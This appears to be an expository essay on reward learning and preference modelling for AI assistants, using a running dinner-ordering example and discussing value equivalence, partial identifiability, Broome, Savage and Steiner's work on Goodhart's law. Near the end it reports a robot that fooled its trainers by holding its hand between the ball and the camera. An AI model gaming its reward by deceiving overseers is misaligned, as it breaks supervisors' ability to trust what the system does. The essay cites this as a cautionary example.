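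Compression works worst for distinctions that rarely matter but have serious consequences when they do. Suppose Ruth has a nut allergy that decides one choice in 1,000, and that without it the model would treat that choice as a coin toss. Including the allergy saves one bit per 1,000 choices. But it takes about five bits to include after 1,000 choices, and that number rises slowly, so at one dinner choice a day the model would score better without the allergy for the first 17 years. Steiner warns that competence is not the same as importance. An assistant with open-ended tasks will meet many distinctions like the allergy, and a record of routine choices may not show which ones could be dangerous to ignore.

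### Differences that don't change a decision

A designer could instead choose the resolution based on the assistant's task. The model would then need to distinguish between two possible reward functions only if they lead to different choices in at least one decision the assistant has to make.

Suppose the assistant orders Ruth's dinner from one of three restaurants, which it rates from 0 to 10 for quality and for cheapness. The bistro scores (9, 2), the trattoria (6, 6) and the canteen (2, 9). If Ruth puts a weight *w* on quality and 1 − *w* on cheapness, they are worth

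$$\text{bistro: } 2 + 7w \qquad \text{trattoria: } 6 \qquad \text{canteen: } 9 - 7w$$

The trattoria beats the canteen when *w* is above 3/7, and the bistro beats the trattoria when *w* is above 4/7, so the assistant only needs to know which of three ranges *w* is in. A question that would show whether *w* is 0.2 or 0.3 has no value of information, because the canteen is best either way.

Suppose a noodle bar opens with scores of (8, 4). It is worth 4 + 4*w*, which is more than the trattoria when *w* is above 1/2 and less than the bistro when *w* is above 2/3.

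| Ruth's weight on quality | Best of the original three | Best of all four |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3/7 | Canteen | Canteen |
| 3/7 to 1/2 | Trattoria | Trattoria |
| 1/2 to 4/7 | Trattoria | Noodle bar |
| 4/7 to 2/3 | Bistro | Noodle bar |
| Above 2/3 | Bistro | Bistro |

The new boundaries are 3/7, 1/2 and 2/3. The old one at 4/7 no longer matters, so a new option can make an old distinction useless as well as create new ones. But if the noodle bar closes on Mondays, the assistant has to make both decisions and needs all four boundaries. If any combination of the four restaurants may be open, it also needs a fifth boundary at 5/11, where the noodle bar and the canteen are equally good. Adding decisions while keeping the old ones can split the ranges further but never merge them, so an assistant that takes on more kinds of task needs a model at least as fine as before.

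Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, develop this idea for models of how the world works. An AI system that plans ahead often uses a Bellman update, which estimates the value of a state *s* from provisional values *v* of the states that might follow:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \text{average of } \left[\, r(s, a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right]$$

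Here the policy π chooses the action *a*, *r* is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and *s*′ is the next state. Two models of the world are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and value function in those sets.

Suppose Ruth cares whether her dinner arrives hot but not which of eight couriers brings it. A model that gets the couriers wrong can still be value equivalent to the true one. If a small model can predict only one of these facts, training it for accuracy may make it predict the courier, because the courier's identity carries up to three bits of information and whether dinner is hot carries at most one. Grimm and colleagues prove that the best-predicting model in a limited class may not be value equivalent to the true one, even when another model in the class is. In simulations that included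 moving through four rooms and balancing a pole, models trained for value equivalence generally produced better behaviour than models trained for accuracy. In the room task, the advantage was largest when the models had to be small.

Value equivalence allows less simplification as the range of uses grows. A model with ten states and three actions has 300 transition probabilities. If the policies cover all three actions, each independent value function lowers the upper limit on the model's free dimensions by 30. With ten such functions, only the true model is still value equivalent.

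### Is the data detailed enough for the task?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the same kind of equivalence to compare what an assistant can learn with what it needs. Some reward functions would produce identical data however much the assistant collected. If *f*(*R*) is the data that reward function *R* would produce, and *g*(*R*) is what the assistant would do with *R*, the data are sufficient when

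$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

Suppose Ruth always picks the dinner she prefers, choosing curry over fish pie and fish pie over pasta. Values of 3, 2 and 0 fit these choices, and so do 3, 1 and 0. Both sets rank the dinners the same way, so an assistant that only has to serve the best dinner available can use either. But her choices aren't enough to decide between a guaranteed fish pie and a restaurant that is equally likely to send curry or pasta. The restaurant's offer is worth 1.5 on average under both sets, so the fish pie is the better choice if it's worth 2, and the restaurant is better if the fish pie is worth 1.

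Noisy choices can reveal more about a person's values than perfect ones. If Ruth followed the noisily rational formula with β = 1, she would pick fish pie over pasta 88% of the time with the first set of values and 73% with the second, so her choices could distinguish the two sets. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on unlimited data and on the exact form of her mistakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places types of data and uses of a reward function in a single ordering, so a designer can check whether a given type of data is enough for a given use.

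The ordering can change when the environment does. Suppose Ruth's usual courier delivers curry hot half the time and cold half the time, and her decisions about whether to order it show that a delivery is worth 3 to her on average. She might value a hot curry at 5 and a cold one at 1, or the other way round. With the usual courier, the difference doesn't matter. But if a new courier delivers curry hot 90% of the time, a delivery is worth 4.6 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when data reveal only such averages, the inferred reward function can give an action any average value in a new environment where that action's outcomes have different odds.

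Their theorem assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome, not only on the action itself. It also suggests collecting data in more than one environment as a remedy. If Ruth's orders from the new courier showed that a delivery was worth 4.6 on average, the two averages together would imply values of 5 for hot curry and 1 for cold. The assistant could also ask her to compare a hot curry with a cold one directly.

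An assistant with open-ended tasks can't rely on exact equivalence, because some pair of options will separate any two values of *w*, however close. But a slightly wrong weight causes only small losses. Suppose one option is better by *a* points for quality and the other by *b* points for cheapness. If the assistant uses ŵ instead of the true *w*, then

$$\text{loss from choosing the wrong option} \le |\hat{w} - w|\,(a + b)$$

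With ratings from 0 to 10, *a* + *b* is at most 20, so Ruth loses at most half a point per decision if the assistant's estimate is within 0.025 of the true weight. The assistant needs only 20 ranges of *w* to get that close. If the stakes were 100 times as large, it would need 2,000 ranges to guarantee the same limit.

A designer who can't list every decision can still use the task to choose a sensible resolution, provided they know how much is at stake and which attributes matter. But if an assistant may one day help arrange Ruth's care in old age, its designer can't yet know which attributes will matter. A more capable assistant can also find or create more options, so the detail it needs depends partly on its abilities.

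### How finely may outcomes differ?

Some of Tversky's students had preferences that ran in a circle, but a model could make them look consistent by describing the outcomes more finely. The philosopher John Broome discusses this in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. Yet he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Perhaps staying at home feels cowardly to him only when he has turned down the mountains. If we treat "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" as different outcomes, the circle becomes a straight line:

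$$\text{home instead of Rome} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountaineering} \succ \text{home instead of mountaineering}$$

Broome worries that if anyone may split outcomes without limit, the requirement of consistency becomes empty. When every outcome carries a label for what the person turned down, no outcome occurs in two different choices, so no two choices can conflict. If Ruth chose between two of her 1,080 dinners at a time, there would be 1,165,320 possible labelled dinners. The assistant could never find her inconsistent, and it couldn't use any of her choices to predict the next one.

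It is sometimes reasonable to split one option into several. A polite guest might choose a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but take the small apple when the alternative is the big one. These preferences look circular if the model includes only the fruit. Adding politeness to the model removes the circularity, and few people would object. But a designer could excuse any mistake in the same way, for example by treating "fish pie when it is first on the list" as something Ruth might want for its own sake.

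Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. This conflicts with moderate Humeanism, the view that no preference is irrational by itself, though some combinations are. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends that view. According to the paper, decision theory assumes that the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the person, and does not address whether the description is legitimate. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović criticises attempts to protect the requirements of rationality by redescribing outcomes.

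An assistant's designer has to choose a description, because the assistant can't start without one. Consistency helps exclude models too fine to learn from, but only after someone has judged which differences a person could reasonably care about. That judgement can depend on the details. A dinner's position on a list is usually irrelevant, but Ruth might have a good reason to pick the first one if a friend had put the list in order for her.

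The statistician Leonard Savage considered a related problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Ideally, he thought, a person would choose once between complete plans for their life, considering every possible consequence. Nobody can do this, so people reason about "small worlds", descriptions that leave out most distinctions. A single outcome in a small world can therefore be a gamble. "Curry delivered" was worth 3 to Ruth, but it included an even chance of a hot curry or a cold one, and 3 was the right value only while those odds held.

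Savage wrote that he couldn't state criteria for selecting small worlds, and suspected that it was a matter of judgement and experience. An open-ended assistant therefore can't rely on any description of outcomes to stay detailed enough. It has to watch for changes in the odds of the possibilities it has grouped into one outcome, and split that outcome when the differences between them start to affect what Ruth should do.

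### How people want to be modelled

Steiner argues that Ruth's own wishes should help decide the matter. On this view, human preferences are parts of the models we use to understand people, and no set of true values exists independently of every model. We can describe a reluctant addict as wanting heroin or as not wanting it without disputing any fact about the addict's behaviour. An assistant therefore has to choose a way of modelling people, and Steiner thinks it should choose one they would approve of. Meta-preferences, as Steiner calls them, include people's preferences about how others model them and about how to settle conflicts between their preferences.

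People generally don't want the most detailed model of their preferences. Steiner points out that extreme detail would lead us to conclude, for example, that people want to do whatever they do, or that they want to obey the laws of physics. Ruth might tell her assistant to ignore what she orders after a late shift because she regards those orders as mistakes. Her instruction would give the assistant the kind of assumption about her reasoning that it can't get from her behaviour alone.

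The word "like" can call for different resolutions in different sentences. "I like dancing" belongs to a model that divides the day into activities, while "I like the taste of sugar" belongs to one that describes brief sensations. It would be absurd for an assistant to conclude that the person should give up dancing to stay home and eat sugar. According to Steiner, we can explain this either as a rule for combining the two models or as a preference in a more detailed one.

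Steiner uses this view to restate Goodhart's law, which is usually taken to mean that a proxy diverges from a person's true values once someone optimises it. In Steiner's version, one reasonable model of the person's values diverges from other reasonable models. The two versions agree in easy cases. For example, some trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of litter they brought from a pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard litter and tear it up. Under any sensible model of their values, the trainers wanted a clean pool, so the scheme clearly failed.

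When models of a person's preferences disagree, the assistant's decision can depend on how it combines them. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a certain meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. Suppose all ten rate Ruth's usual curry at 8. If one of the models were true and the assistant didn't know which, averaging the ratings would make sense, and the first meal would win with 101.8. Steiner thinks the assistant should instead give more weight to the low ratings or penalise disagreement, and so serve the curry, because people don't want an assistant to act on one model's extreme rating when the others rate the meal poorly.

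One commenter objected that we can describe all this without several models, by saying that a person has many preferences that sometimes conflict, especially in unfamiliar situations. For example, someone deciding whether to divert a runaway tram may want both to save lives and to avoid killing anyone. The commenter compared these preferences to subagents, or smaller agents within the person.

Steiner accepted the rephrasing but thought "subagents" suggested a few dozen mostly separate characters who bargain with one another. The models Steiner has in mind are more like 10,000 overlapping descriptions, and most of them don't bargain. Even a thermostat can be described in several ways without containing several agents. The reader replied that Steiner was asking how an AI system would model a person, whereas the reader was asking how human motivation works.

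If Ruth's conflicting preferences correspond to separate mechanisms in her brain, a finer model could show how many there are, but if they belong to descriptions of her, the number depends partly on how the designer describes her. Either way, the assistant still has to decide what to do when the preferences conflict.

In a discussion of *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a critic raises a stronger objection. They say they prefer a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is wrong about a fact. They compare preferences to temperature, which is real even though we can express it with different numbers. Dennett rejects a similar comparison by the philosopher Donald Davidson, because Celsius and Fahrenheit readings never conflict, whereas two accounts of a person can make conflicting predictions. Both points can be right, since every reasonable model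 of the critic includes the preference against agony. The choice of model doesn't matter there, but it does matter for Ruth's fish pie after a late shift.

Letting people choose is also circular, because the assistant needs a model of Ruth to learn how she wants to be modelled. Steiner acknowledges that the model it ends up with depends on the one it starts with. Two assistants that began with different assumptions might each conclude that she approved of its approach. Her answers about modelling, like her other answers, may also depend on how the assistant asks. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the series, Steiner accepts the self-reference and lists unsolved problems, such as how to compare preferences between models and how to turn people's meta-preferences into changes in how an AI system learns.

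Steiner's main safeguard for open-ended tasks is to keep the world in situations where reasonable models of people's preferences roughly agree. Human supervision can help, but only while the supervisors understand what the system is doing. In one experiment, a robot being trained to pick up a ball fooled its trainers by holding its hand between the ball and the camera. Methods that limit an AI system's effects can keep it away from strange situations, but Steiner notes that most give people little control over how the system models them.

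A commenter pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies. This can also happen to one person. If Ruth takes a job abroad, her assistant can't stay within the shops, dinners and habits its models agree on. It can favour choices that are easy to reverse and ask her as it goes. But she can't postpone some choices, such as where to live, and she may not know which differences between the options matter to her until she has lived there for a while.
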